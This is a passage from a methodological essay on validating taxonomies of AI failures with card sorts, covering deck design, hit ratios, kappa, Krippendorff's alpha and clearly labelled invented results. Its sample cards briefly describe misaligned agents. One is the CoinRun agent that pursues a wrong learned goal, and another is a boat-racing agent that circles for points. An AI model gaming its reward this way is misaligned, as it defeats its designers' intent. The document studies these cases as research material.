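| Quality management, round 3 | 89 | 89% | |

The manufacturing project discarded 58 of its 163 cards and ended without showing its last 15 rewordings to anyone new. The quality project discarded none in its first two revisions, and its score fell at first and then rose.

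For a taxonomy of AI failures, the quality project is a much better model. A questionnaire writer can drop a bad question because another will do the same job, but a taxonomy still has to classify a case of AI failure after its card is removed. Suppose that every sorter puts 20 cards in the target category, and that only half the sorters put each of another 10 cards there. The hit ratio is (20 + 5) / 30, or 83%. Deleting those 10 cards would raise it to 100% without changing any definition.

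When sorters can't agree on a card, the authors should check the definitions first, and reword the card only if it misled sorters about the facts. They should keep the card in the deck and in the published results. The next round also needs some cards that nobody consulted during the revision, since the authors may have fitted their definitions to the old cards.

Using new sorters in each round matters for a similar reason. Someone who has sorted once, asked questions and heard the answers has started to learn what the author means, and a better score in the second round might only reflect that. Nahm and colleagues tested their instructions on a separate person beforehand, but let sorters ask as many questions as they needed to understand the procedure. With a taxonomy, sorters would soon be asking "would you call this misuse?", and any helpful reply is coaching. It would be safer for someone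 other than the author to run the session, answer only by rereading the definitions, and write down every question, because a definition needs work if several people ask the same thing about it.

Denford rejects the view that a card placed outside its target category is a sorter's error, because the exercise is meant to check the researcher's categories against other people's independent perceptions.

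### Which cases become cards

The choice of cases can decide the result of a card sort. In 1981, Chi and colleagues asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 physics problems. The doctoral students grouped them by underlying principle, such as Newton's laws, and the undergraduates by surface features, such as blocks on inclined planes. Attempts to repeat this frequently fail. In *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) attribute these failures to the problems used. They had experts and novices categorise a large and varied set, then looked at many small subsets of it, and found that surprisingly few problems were needed to distinguish the two groups, if chosen carefully. An author who is free to pick a small set of cases therefore has a lot of control over what the sort will find.

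A card sort is more likely to contradict the taxonomy's author if someone else chooses the cases. That person can draw some at random from a collection that predates the taxonomy, such as a database of AI incidents, and invite critics to nominate others that they think will fit it badly. The organisers should report the two sets separately, since a poor score on cases picked for their difficulty doesn't mean that the taxonomy fails on ordinary ones.

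The deck should also make a rival grouping possible. The biology team learned this from a pilot in which 122 students sorted 26 unsystematically chosen problems, and the results were unwieldy. For the real task, they used 16 problems, one for each combination of four kinds of organism and four biological concepts. Each group in a sort by organism would therefore contain one problem from every group in a sort by concept.

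In a deck of AI cases, the taxonomy's categories can easily coincide with the technologies involved. If every misuse card is about bioweapons and every accident card is about cars, sorters can reproduce the taxonomy perfectly by sorting on technology, without considering intention. A better deck would have an accident, a misuse and a structural case for each of four areas, such as vehicles, weapons, finance and chatbots. Real incidents probably won't fill all twelve places, so the organisers would need to invent a few cases.

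Splitting up the deck can make some contradictions impossible. In *A Q-Sorting Methodology for Computer-Adaptive Surveys*, Sabbaghan, Gardner and Chua (2016) gave sorters the questions from one top-level category at a time because hierarchical surveys can have over 500 questions. They acknowledge that sorters who see only one category can't move a question to another top-level category where it may belong. Similarly, if sorters received the inner and outer cases from the seven kinds of misalignment separately, nobody could put gradient misalignment under outer, where the commenter said it belonged.

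The organisers should publish whichever cards they choose. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) describes an attempt to give Chi's task to a language model using 60 old exam questions, because the original cards were unavailable. The biology team didn't publish its problems, so that students wouldn't see them, but supplied them on request. There is little reason to keep cards about AI failures secret once the sorting is over.

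### Wording and detail

Here are two possible cards for the CoinRun experiment:

- "The reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal. It competently pursued that goal when the researchers changed the levels."
- "An agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end."

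The first card never uses the word "inner", but it's close to a definition of inner misalignment, so a sorter could match the two without knowing anything about AI. The second card gives the sorter something to classify. The biology team edited its problems to remove jargon and words that pointed directly to the concepts. The same editing would help here, and it should remove both the category names and words that imply a verdict, such as "attacker", "unforeseen" or "competitive pressure".

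One way to check for leftover wording cues is to give the cards to people outside the field, with the category names but no definitions. If they sort them into the intended categories as often as the experts do, the experts may also have been matching words.

Cards also need to be at a similar level of detail. *Card Sorting Mistakes Made and Lessons Learned* (UXmatters, 2007) describes projects with 100 cards at mixed levels and sorters from four or five market segments. These projects became hard to manage and taught the practitioners little, so they switched to a series of smaller sorts, starting with broad topics and then examining the uncertain ones. In an AI deck, "AI-enabled cyberattacks" is already a category, so it doesn't belong beside a card about one hacker attacking one power grid.

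How far back a card traces the causes matters even more, since changing that alone can move the *Challenger* disaster from "accident" to "structural". Shah's quiz had a similar problem, because only its second scenario included the AI's reasons. The organisers can require every card to cover the same points: what happened, what each party wanted, what they knew and what pressures they were under. Cards should mark any unknown point as unknown, so that sorters don't have to guess whether an omission means something.

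Some sorters will also need background on the items. An ethics researcher may never have heard of CoinRun, for example, and an alignment researcher may not know how a welfare agency scores claimants. *Card Sorting: Current Practices and Beyond* argues that researchers are far too optimistic about how well participants know the items, and recommends a description for each one. Psychologists used to print the description on the back of the card.

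### Sorters and the answers open to them

Authors can't test their own taxonomy by sorting the cards themselves. In *Card Sorting Frequently Asked Questions*, Donna Spencer answers "Not really" when asked whether a team that shuffles its own content around a table has done a card sort. Her reason is that a card sort involves the people who will use the result. For a taxonomy of AI risk, those people might include incident investigators and regulators as well as researchers.

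It is less clear how expert the sorters need to be. *Novices Perform Like Experts on a Closed Card Sort* compared novices with experts on open and closed sorts, and the novices tended to match the experts only when the researchers supplied the categories. The categories seem to have given the novices the structure they lacked. So a high score in a closed sort needn't reflect any expertise, and an open sort makes far more use of what experts know.

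Low agreement between sorters can result from careless sorting as well as from a vaguely worded taxonomy. To help tell these apart, Sabbaghan and colleagues add duplicate cards and distractors, which are cards that plainly fit no category. In a survey about cafés, one distractor was "The education level is sufficient." Someone who separates two identical cards or puts the distractor in a category probably wasn't paying attention. Sabbaghan and colleagues also keep sorters unaware of the study's design and of each other. This is harder in a field as small as alignment research, where many people will recognise a taxonomy and know who wrote it.

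Then there is the question of which answers to allow. Nahm and colleagues included a category for items that fitted nowhere, so that nobody had to force a card into a group. Shah's quiz offered "ambiguous", which was better than nothing, but a researcher could choose it for several unrelated reasons. A taxonomy test should keep these apart:

- **Fits none** points to a gap in the taxonomy.
- **Fits several** points to overlap, and sorters should name the categories they mean.
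- **Not enough information** points to a fault in the card.

A cautious sorter could use these piles to avoid every hard decision. To address this, the organisers can also ask which category the sorter would pick if they had to, and report both answers. If they force a choice and report only that, they will not discover overlaps like those Shah and colleagues acknowledge in the Google DeepMind scheme.

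### Online sorts and smaller decks

Experts on AI risk are scattered and busy, so most sorts will have to run online, and there will be pressure to keep them short.

Moving a card sort from paper to a screen seems to have little effect on the results. *The Usability of Computerized Card Sorting* summarises earlier research that found no significant differences between manual and electronic sorts in accuracy, the number of categories or the results of closed sorts. *Using Card Sorts for Understanding Website Information Architectures* also found no significant differences with cards from museum and news sites, although people took longer online, especially if English wasn't their first language.

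*Manual Versus Online Card Sorts* (Denford and Schobel, 2018) did find a significant difference between a manual sort with an observer and an online sort without one. Both the medium and the observer changed, but the earlier studies suggest that the medium matters little, so the observer is the likelier cause, as Denford and Schobel also suspect. It's unclear which version to trust. An observer might make people more careful, or might nudge them towards the answer they think is wanted, particularly if the observer wrote the taxonomy. At the least, organisers shouldn't run a workshop for safety researchers and email a link to ethics researchers, because they couldn't tell a difference between the communities from an effect of the observer.

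To shorten a sort, organisers often give each person a random part of the deck. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025), in *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models*, tested this with 160 people in the United Kingdom. All three are affiliated with UXtweak, whose sorting tool has this option. Each participant did an open sort of either electrical goods or banking terms, using either all 50 cards or a random 30. For each pair of cards, the researchers calculated how often people who saw both grouped them together. The correlation between the full-deck and reduced-deck results was 0.93 for electrical goods and 0.78 for banking terms. AI failures are surely more like banking terms, since they are abstract and many sorters will find some of them unfamiliar.

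The smaller deck cut the median time for the banking sort from about 12.5 minutes to 9, but it also means that fewer sorters judge each pair of cards. If each sorter gets 30 of 50 cards, the chance of getting both cards in a given pair is 30/50 × 29/49, or about 36%, so only about 14 of 40 sorters judge each pair. In the banking sort, 25 people with the smaller deck were needed to reach a correlation of 0.90 with their whole group's result, compared with 14 people with the full deck. Kuric and colleagues recommend 25 to 35 sorters when each sees 60% of the cards.

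Reduced decks also caused a problem that more sorters may not fix. The most popular groupings looked less popular and some rarer ones looked more popular, an effect the researchers call "falsely amplified dissent". For electrical goods, the number of distinct themes in people's groups rose from 39 to 59. This would seriously distort a study of whether experts agree, because it would make them look more divided than they are. The effect may be milder in a closed sort, where the categories are fixed, but the experiment didn't include one. A deck of about 25 cards that everyone sorts in full avoids the problem.

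### A design with two writing teams

Even careful authors write cards with their own categories in mind. Having other people describe the same cases is one way to find out how much this matters. The design below is a proposal, and all the results in it are invented.

Suppose researchers want to test a taxonomy of alignment failures that includes outer and inner misalignment. A coordinator with no stake in the taxonomy collects 24 failures, some chosen at random from published experiments and incident reports and others supplied by critics, and writes a fact sheet of about a page on each. The taxonomy's authors read the fact sheets and record a target category for each failure. They then write a card of up to 120 words on each one. An outside team that has never seen the taxonomy writes its own 24 cards from the same fact sheets. A checker corrects factual errors in both sets of cards and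 removes any category names.

The sorters are alignment researchers and AI ethics researchers. Within each group, each person is randomly assigned either the authors' cards or the outside team's. Everyone has the same definitions and the same three extra piles, and sorts online without an observer. Any difference between the two halves of a group must then come from the cards or from chance differences between the people who got each set. Those chance differences could be considerable, because with 75 participants, as in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, each of the four combinations of group and card set would have fewer than 20 sorters on average.

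| Pattern | Alignment researchers, authors' cards | Alignment researchers, outside cards | Ethics researchers, authors' cards | Ethics researchers, outside cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 83% | 84% | 81% |
| B | 86% | 52% | 84% | 50% |
| C | 85% | 83% | 54% | 52% |
| D | 86% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| E | 49% | 47% | 50% | 46% |
| F | 58% | 82% | 55% | 80% |

Pattern A is the hoped-for result. It means that people from both communities can apply the definitions to cases that someone else has described.

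In pattern B, both communities depend on the authors' wording. The authors may have written their verdicts into the cards, as in the first CoinRun card above, or the outside team may have left out a fact that the definitions require, such as what the reward actually was. The extra piles help to distinguish these explanations. If sorters put many of the outside team's cards under "not enough information", the organisers should add the missing facts and run the sort again. If sorters confidently put those cards in other categories, the agreement on the authors' cards probably came from their wording.

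Pattern C suggests that alignment researchers share an understanding that isn't in the definitions, perhaps from years of reading the same forums. The taxonomy's authors could write fuller definitions or stop offering it to people outside alignment research.

Pattern D is worse for the taxonomy's authors. Their wording adds 31 points among alignment researchers and 2 among ethics researchers, as we would expect if the cards contained cues that only insiders recognise. Without those cues, even insiders can't apply the definitions reliably.

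Under pattern E the taxonomy fails with everybody, so the next step is to check where the cards went. If most sorters put the same cards in the same wrong category, for example CoinRun under outer misalignment, the definitions pick out a stable class of cases, but not the one the author intended. If the cards are scattered, the definitions hardly pick out any stable class.

Pattern F would be an odd result but a cheerful one, because the categories work and the authors are just bad at describing cases.

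The taxonomy's author should commit in advance to what they would change under each pattern of results, because afterwards it is too easy to blame any bad result on the cards. They should also look at each case separately, since a few cards with very poor results could cause a drop of 30 points.

If there is only one outside team, its writing habits could be mistaken for the effect of independence. Two or three outside teams would show how much hit ratios vary between any two sets of writers. The fact sheets are a harder problem because both decks depend on them. If the coordinator left out the pressure on Uber's engineers, neither team could put it on a card, and the crash would look more like an accident to everyone. The organisers should therefore publish the fact sheets with both decks and all the placements, so that a critic who thinks the coordinator omitted something can add it and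 rerun the sort.

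## What does a hit ratio show?

After a closed sort, the organisers can count hits, which are placements of a card in the category that the taxonomy's author intended. Moore and Benbasat used this count to judge their questionnaire items. For a single card, the hit ratio is the share of sorters who put it in its intended category. For a category, it is the share of hits among all placements of the cards intended for that category. For a whole taxonomy, it is the share of hits among all placements. If sorters can also answer "fits none", Nahm and colleagues count that answer as a miss.

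### A worked placement matrix

Suppose 10 researchers each sort 12 cards about AI harms. The author intended four cards each for misuse, accident and structural risk, and every sorter puts every card in one of the three. The results, which are invented, make up this placement matrix:

| Target category | Placed in misuse | Placed in accident | Placed in structural | Hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
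| Misuse | 34 | 2 | 4 | 85% |
| Accident | 2 | 26 | 12 | 65% |
| Structural | 4 | 12 | 24 | 60% |

The hits lie on the diagonal and add up to 84 of 120 placements, so the overall hit ratio is 70%. Of the 36 misses, 24 are between accident and structural risk, 12 in each direction. If the misses were spread evenly over the three pairs of categories, only 12 would fall between these two. These sorters recognise misuse fairly well, and mostly differ from the author over where accidents end and structural risks begin.

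The overall figure of 70% does not show this. Nahm and colleagues' two projects both began with an overall hit ratio of 84%, but the ratio was only 67% for "level of communication" in the manufacturing project and only 55% for "customer orientation" in the quality project.

The overall hit ratio also depends on how many cards each category has. With eight misuse cards, two accident cards and two structural cards, the same three category ratios would give 77.5% overall, even though the experts would be no better at telling the categories apart.

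### Correcting for chance

Someone who sorted the cards without reading them would still get some hits. To allow for this, the organisers can calculate a version of Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient that researchers more often use to compare two sorters with each other:

κ = (*h* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *h* is the hit ratio and *c* is the hit ratio expected by chance. Multiplying each category's share of the cards by its share of the placements and adding up the results gives *c*. In the example, each of the three categories has a third of both, so *c* is 3 × (1/3 × 1/3), or one third. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.55, which means the sorters got 55% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

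Raw hit ratios from taxonomies of different sizes aren't comparable, because random sorting produces more hits when there are fewer categories. With equal numbers of cards per category, a hit ratio of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40 for two categories and 0.65 for seven. A seven-category taxonomy with a hit ratio of 60% has a kappa of 0.53, which is still higher than that of the two-category taxonomy with 70%.

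Even after correcting for chance, some taxonomies are easier to sort than others because their categories are less alike. Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019), in *Content Validation Guidelines*, had people sort the items of 112 questionnaire scales, each mixed with items from two related scales. The more closely a scale correlated with the other two, the lower its hit ratio tended to be (r = −0.55). A fair comparison of two AI taxonomies therefore needs the same cases and comparable sorters as well as the correction for chance.

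### Scores for a single card

Anderson and Gerbing (1991) proposed two scores for individual items in *Predicting the Performance of Measures in a Confirmatory Factor Analysis*. They wanted to identify bad questionnaire items before anyone spent money on a full survey. The *proportion of substantive agreement* is simply the item's hit ratio:

*psa* = *n*c / *N*

where *N* is the number of sorters and *n*c is the number who chose the target. The *substantive-validity coefficient* also takes account of the strongest rival:

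*csv* = (*n*c − *n*o) / *N*

where *n*o is the largest number of sorters who chose any one other category. It runs from −1, when everyone chooses the same wrong category, to 1, when everyone chooses the target. In Anderson and Gerbing's own test, two groups of 20 undergraduates sorted 35 items among five personality traits, and both scores predicted how well the items later measured those traits in a statistical model.

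Here is one way in which the four accident cards could have produced the 26 hits and 14 misses in the matrix:

| Accident card | Misuse | Accident | Structural | *psa* | *csv* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat-racing agent circles for points | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Car misreads a road sign | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chatbot gives a wrong drug dose | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Uber crash | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

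The category's 65% is an average of three decent cards and one on which the sorters disagreed with the author's placement. The *csv* also separates cards that have the same hit ratio. If all three misses on the chatbot card had gone to structural risk, its *psa* would still be 0.70, but its *csv* would fall to 0.40, because *csv* is lower when the misses are concentrated in one rival category.

### Small samples and stubborn sorters

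The 7 hits out of 10 on the chatbot card come from only ten people, and another ten might have answered differently. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the share of hits among all comparable sorters. For an observed share *p* from *n* sorters, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 7 out of 10, this is about 40% to 89%. The card might be one that most experts would place elsewhere, or one that nearly all of them would get "right". With 28 hits from 40 sorters, the interval narrows to about 55% to 82%, which is still wide.

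Chance-corrected scores are just as fragile when there are few cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) has a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, with feasibility ratings on a four-point scale. The author and a second rater gave the same rating on five of seven items. Kappa was 0.74 under a weighting that gives partial credit for near misses, but agreement on one more item would have raised it to 0.87. Without weighting, kappa was 0.53. The paper sensibly reports the raw counts as well, and its author had committed to the weighting before comparing any ratings.

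Treating all 120 placements in the worked example as one large sample gives an interval of about 61% to 77% for the overall hit ratio, which is too narrow because each sorter made 12 of the placements using the same understanding of the definitions. Suppose three of the ten sorters think that every accident has structural causes, and put all four accident cards under structural risk. They would account for all 12 misses from accident to structural, and the other seven sorters would have a hit ratio of 26 out of 28, or 93%, on those cards. The row in the matrix would be the same as before, but there would be nothing wrong with the Uber card. The 12 misses would come from three people who disagree with the author about what "structural" means, so they would be closer to three pieces of evidence than to 12.

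A rough correction divides the number of placements by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cards per sorter and ρ measures how strongly hits and misses are correlated within one sorter's placements. If ρ is 0.2, the 120 placements are equivalent to about 38 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 54% to 82%.

The organisers can avoid guessing ρ by using a cluster bootstrap. They draw ten sorters at random from the original ten, allowing repeats and keeping each person's placements together, then recalculate the hit ratio. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the ratio varies. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) uses the same method with whole reviews as the clusters. Resampling sorters accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of sorters. There is separate uncertainty about how well the taxonomy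 would work on different cases, and four cards per category are far too few to estimate it.

### Rating instead of sorting

When sorters split evenly between two categories, they may belong to two camps, or they may all think the card fits both and have picked at random. A sort can't distinguish these cases unless it has an option such as "fits several". Hinkin and Tracey (1999) replaced sorting with rating, in which each judge scores how well every item matches every definition, for example from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). This suits the dispute over structural risk, because a judge who regards structure as a perspective on all cases can rate the Uber crash highly as both an accident and a structural risk.

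Colquitt and colleagues turned these ratings into two indices. The first, *htc*, is the average rating on the intended definition divided by the number of points on the scale. The second, *htd*, measures distinctiveness. It is the average gap between the rating on the intended definition and the ratings on the others, divided by the number of points minus one.

Because *htd* averages the gaps between the target category and the others, a large gap from one category can hide an overlap with another, which is the problem that matters for a taxonomy. Suppose judges use a seven-point scale and give the Uber crash average ratings of 5.4 for accident, 5.8 for structural risk and 1.6 for misuse. If its target is accident, the gaps are −0.4 and 3.8. Their average is 1.7, and dividing by 6 gives an *htd* of 0.28. Colquitt and colleagues would label that "strong" for a questionnaire scale, even though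 the judges thought structural risk fitted better. Anyone using *htd* on a taxonomy should also report the gap from the highest-rated other category, here −0.4.

Rating also takes a lot of work. Hinkin and Tracey's 57 business students each made 156 ratings, comparing 39 items with four definitions. Howard (2018), in *Scale Pretesting*, suspects that this burden is one reason the method never became as popular as sorting. With 25 AI cases and seven categories, each expert would need to make 175 ratings, so it may be better to sort first and then collect ratings only for the disputed cases.

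### Where the cut-offs come from

The available guidance on what hit ratio is good enough is weaker than it looks. Nahm and colleagues acknowledge that there are no established guidelines. Sabbaghan, Gardner and Chua (2017) set out to find a "good enough" threshold for their own kind of sort in *A Threshold for a Q-Sorting Methodology for Computer-Adaptive Surveys*, but left it to future work.

Some researchers require a card to reach at least 0.75 on both of Anderson and Gerbing's scores, *psa* and *csv*. Colquitt and colleagues traced one use of this rule to Hinkin's 1998 discussion of his own doctoral dissertation. Requiring both is redundant because *csv* can never be higher than *psa*, so any card that reaches 0.75 on *csv* also reaches it on *psa*.

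Nahm and colleagues mention that several studies from the 1980s accepted kappa scores above 0.65. They also cite a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch for verbal labels for different values, and use these to describe 0.73 as moderate, if almost excellent. *Beyond Training* cites the same paper and calls 0.74 "substantial". At least one of them has the labels wrong, but a reader can't tell from either label whether a taxonomy is good enough for a particular job.

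Howard also objects to the common practice of choosing the cut-off after seeing the results, to keep the number of items the researchers wanted. Howard prefers cut-offs from a significance test, under which a card can't pass if only half of the sorters choose its target, however many sorters there are. A one-sided test against 50% at the usual 5% level requires 9 hits from 10 sorters, 15 from 20, or 20 from 30. This guards against luck, but with many sorters a card can pass despite weak agreement. With 400 sorters, a hit ratio of 55% is enough, and a regulator could do little with a category that 45% of experts apply differently.

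Colquitt and colleagues measured how well published scales do. They recruited 6,240 American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 5,150 after checks for careless answers. Some sorted and the rest rated. The median scale had a *psa* of 0.82 and a *csv* of 0.63. They count a *psa* of 0.91 or more as very strong and anything from 0.39 to 0.71 as weak, so the 65% for accident cards would be weak. They also adjust for how similar the rival scales are. A *csv* of 0.70 is moderate if the rivals are loosely related, strong if they are fairly close, and very strong if they are very close.

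These benchmarks are much better than a number from a dissertation, but they don't transfer to expert sorts of AI cases. The items were questionnaire statements, and the judges were lay people who had to read the definitions literally. Colquitt and colleagues warn against applying the benchmarks to doctoral students or academics, who may recognise an item from a well-known scale and never compare it with the definition. An alignment researcher could easily recognise the CoinRun card and place it without checking the definition.

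Some of the published bands also don't match the scores. Each band is meant to cover a fifth of the 112 scales, but the lowest band for *htc* ends at 0.59, and no scale scored below 0.60. The median *psa* falls in the "strong" band, which should begin at the 60th percentile.

There is no good absolute standard for a hit ratio, so the most informative comparison is probably with a rival taxonomy, using the same cases. A hit ratio of 70% for a new taxonomy is encouraging if the best existing one gets 50%, but a reason to abandon the new one if the existing one gets 85%.

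### The target is the author's opinion

A hit ratio measures how much other people agree with the author, who may be wrong. If all ten sorters put the Uber crash under structural risk instead of the author's category, its hit ratio would be zero even though the sorters all agreed with each other. Some taxonomies rest largely on one person's judgment. While developing the categories in *The AI risk repository* (2024), one author coded all 577 remaining risks, and the co-authors then gave feedback on the revised taxonomy. If later sorters disagreed with one of those codes, the code might need correcting.

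An easy remedy is to let critics set targets too, before the sort, and score the same placements against each set. In the example, if a critic changed only the target for the Uber crash, to structural risk, the crash would score 8 hits instead of 2, and the overall hit ratio would rise from 70% to 75%. The author could gain the same five points by changing that target after seeing the results, without improving the taxonomy, so the organisers should record every target in advance.

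Using the sorters' most popular category as the target, to avoid relying on the author's opinion, inflates the hit ratio because some category usually gets the most placements even by chance. If ten sorters each placed a card at random in one of three categories, the most popular category would get 49% of the placements on average, not 33%. Measuring agreement between sorters directly is better.

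The other half of the objection is that authors can keep revising until they succeed. *SoK* (2026), which presents a taxonomy of influences on cybersecurity incident response, required a kappa between coders of at least 0.61. The first round gave 0.39. Revising the names and descriptions raised it to 0.527, and a second revision raised it to 0.721, at which point the revisions stopped. They may well have improved the taxonomy, but stopping at the first pass also makes it easier to pass by luck. Suppose 60% of experts would put a card in its target category, and the card needs at least 8 hits from 10 sorters to pass. It has a 17% chance of passing in any one round. Over four rounds with new sorters, it has a 52% chance of passing at least once, even if the revisions change nothing.

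The obvious protection is a final round after the taxonomy's authors stop revising it, with new sorters, new cards and a commitment to publish the result whatever it is. Earlier scores can't replace this round because, as *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* points out, agreement on a draft taxonomy does not carry over to the revised one. In *SoK*, a researcher who had not helped to develop the taxonomy later coded all 105 papers in parallel with one of the original team. The team then discussed the discrepancies and adjusted the taxonomy, so the final version was untested.

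*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which sorts the failures of AI agents into six clusters, argues that agreement between independent teams on similar categories is better evidence than one team's consistency. The principle is right, but the paper's own evidence of agreement is weak. It cites the close match between its clusters and those of MAST, an earlier taxonomy of multi-agent failures, but MAST's categories were among the sixty or so from which it built the clusters.

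Lambert and Newman (2022), in *Construct Development and Validation in Three Practical Steps*, warn that following a checklist does not guarantee good measurement. A taxonomy could pass every test above and still lack a category for an important kind of harm, because a hit ratio covers only the cases in the deck.

### Merge, redefine, split or drop

The misses are more useful to an author than the hit ratio because they suggest what to change. The table shows four invented patterns for the 40 placements of accident cards.

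| Misuse | Accident | Structural | Fits none | Other evidence | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 12 | 0 | Structural cards go to accident just as often | Merge the two, or add a rule for choosing between them |
| 2 | 26 | 12 | 0 | Structural cards almost never go to accident | Redefine: narrow "structural" or widen "accident" |
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 0 | Two cards get nearly all the hits, and the other two almost none | Split the category, or move the two cards |
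| 9 | 12 | 10 | 9 | Every card scatters | Rewrite the definition once, then drop the category |

The first row matches the worked example, but in the version with four named cards, 8 of the 12 misses from accident to structural came from the Uber crash alone. Sorters placed the other three accident cards under structural risk only 4 times out of 30. So the author should look at the individual cards before merging or otherwise changing the categories, and here should start by asking why the Uber crash counts as an accident.

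A better hit ratio is never a sufficient reason to merge categories, because merging can't lower the ratio, and a taxonomy with one category would score 100%. If accident and structural risk became one category, the 24 misses between them would turn into hits, the overall ratio would rise from 70% to 90%, and kappa would rise from 0.55 to 0.78. The author also needs to show that nobody loses a distinction they need. That would be hard for accident and structural risk, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the structural perspective to point to different remedies. A rule for choosing between the two categories would be better than merging them. One example is the counterfactual in Shah and colleagues' definition, which arguably keeps the Uber crash out of structural risk.

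Splitting a category often lowers the hit ratio, even when the split is a good one, because it gives sorters one more chance to disagree with the author. *The AI risk repository* created its subcategory for AI with dangerous capabilities by splitting an existing one, which an author who cared only about hit ratios would have had little reason to do.

An author who drops a category should keep its cards in the next deck and see where new sorters put them. If most of them go into one of the remaining categories, the dropped one was unnecessary. If many end up under "fits none", the cases still need a category, and the author has to define it better.

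## How is agreement between sorters measured?

Sorters agree when they put a card in the same category, whether or not it is the author's target category, so ten sorters can agree perfectly and still score no hits. If five of ten sorters put a card in its target category, its hit ratio is 50% wherever the other five put it, but agreement is higher if those five all chose the same other category than if they chose several different ones.

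Most measures of agreement count pairs of sorters. Ten sorters form 45 pairs. If two of them place a card under accident and eight place it under structural risk, one pair agrees on accident and 28 pairs agree on structural risk, so 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64%, agree. The average of this share over all the cards is the observed agreement, *P*o. An agreement coefficient then allows for the agreement expected by chance, *P*e, with the same formula as the chance-corrected hit ratio:

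coefficient = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

The main agreement coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything lower. They differ mostly in their definition of chance agreement.

### Two sorters, several sorters and missing cards

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, compares two sorters who have both sorted every card. To get chance agreement, multiply the two sorters' shares for each category and add up the results:

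*P*e = Σ *p*1c × *p*2c

If one sorter calls 30% of cards accidents and the other calls 45% accidents, they would agree on "accident" by chance for 13.5% of cards. Kappa assumes that the sorters work independently and put each card in exactly one category, and it treats all disagreements as equally serious. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) mentions an earlier, similar statistic in Francis Galton's 1892 book on fingerprints.

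Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles more than two sorters. It uses the average agreement over all pairs for *P*o, and for *P*e it squares each category's share of all the placements and adds up the squares. Here are three cards and ten sorters, with invented results:

| Card | Misuse | Accident | Structural | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker attacks a power grid | 10 | 0 | 0 | 45 of 45 (100%) |
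| Would-be dictator loses control of an AI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| Uber crash | 0 | 2 | 8 | 29 of 45 (64%) |

The observed agreement is (1 + 0.444 + 0.644) / 3, or 0.696. The categories received 15, 7 and 8 of the 30 placements, so chance agreement is 0.500² + 0.233² + 0.267², or 0.376. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.696 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376), or about 0.51.

*Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) points out that Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of sorters for every card, but not the same people. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain that it extends not Cohen's kappa but Scott's pi (1955), which pools everyone's placements before estimating chance agreement. They advise using a version of Cohen's kappa when the same people judge every case, because it allows for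 each person's tendency to favor certain categories. Fleiss' kappa seems better for testing a taxonomy, because a sorter who hardly ever chooses "structural" probably understands the word differently from the others, and the test should count that as disagreement.

The choice between the Cohen version and Fleiss' kappa often makes little difference. In a hypothetical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians each classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. The Cohen version gives 0.45 and Fleiss' kappa gives 0.44. Removing one obstetrician, who called 60% of the traces abnormal when the others called between 30% and 45% abnormal, has a much larger effect. Average agreement rises from 73% to 88%, and the Cohen version rises to 0.75. When a card sort gives a low coefficient, its organisers should check the agreement between each pair of sorters before they blame the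 definitions.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*o / *D*e

*D*o is the average distance between two placements of the same card, and *D*e is the average distance between any two placements in the whole data set. For ordinary categories, the distance is 0 if the placements match and 1 if they don't. When every card has the same number of sorters, alpha is Fleiss' kappa with a small correction that multiplies the expected disagreement by *n* / (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of placements. In the example, the corrected expected disagreement is 0.624 × 30/29, or 0.646, so alpha is 1 − 0.304 / 0.646, or 0.53.

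Alpha's main advantage is that it works with any number of observers, any type of scale and missing data (Krippendorff, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, 2021). Each card counts in proportion to its number of placements, and a card that only one person sorted is excluded. If only five people had seen the dictator card, and they had split three to two, alpha would be 0.58. Because alpha allows missing data, it suits the reduced decks that Kuric and colleagues tested, where each person sees only some of the cards.

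For ratings on a scale, alpha can use squared differences as distances. If two people rate the severity of an incident as 4 and 5, the distance is 1, but if they rate it as 1 and 5, the distance is 16. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) replaced its planned Fleiss' kappa with alpha and a related coefficient, partly because Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the grades.

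Alpha can be negative when raters disagree systematically. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of −0.203 on one factor when three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists' scores differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on five-point scales. If one rater always scores low and another always scores high, their ratings match less often than two ratings drawn at random from the pool.

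### The kappa paradox

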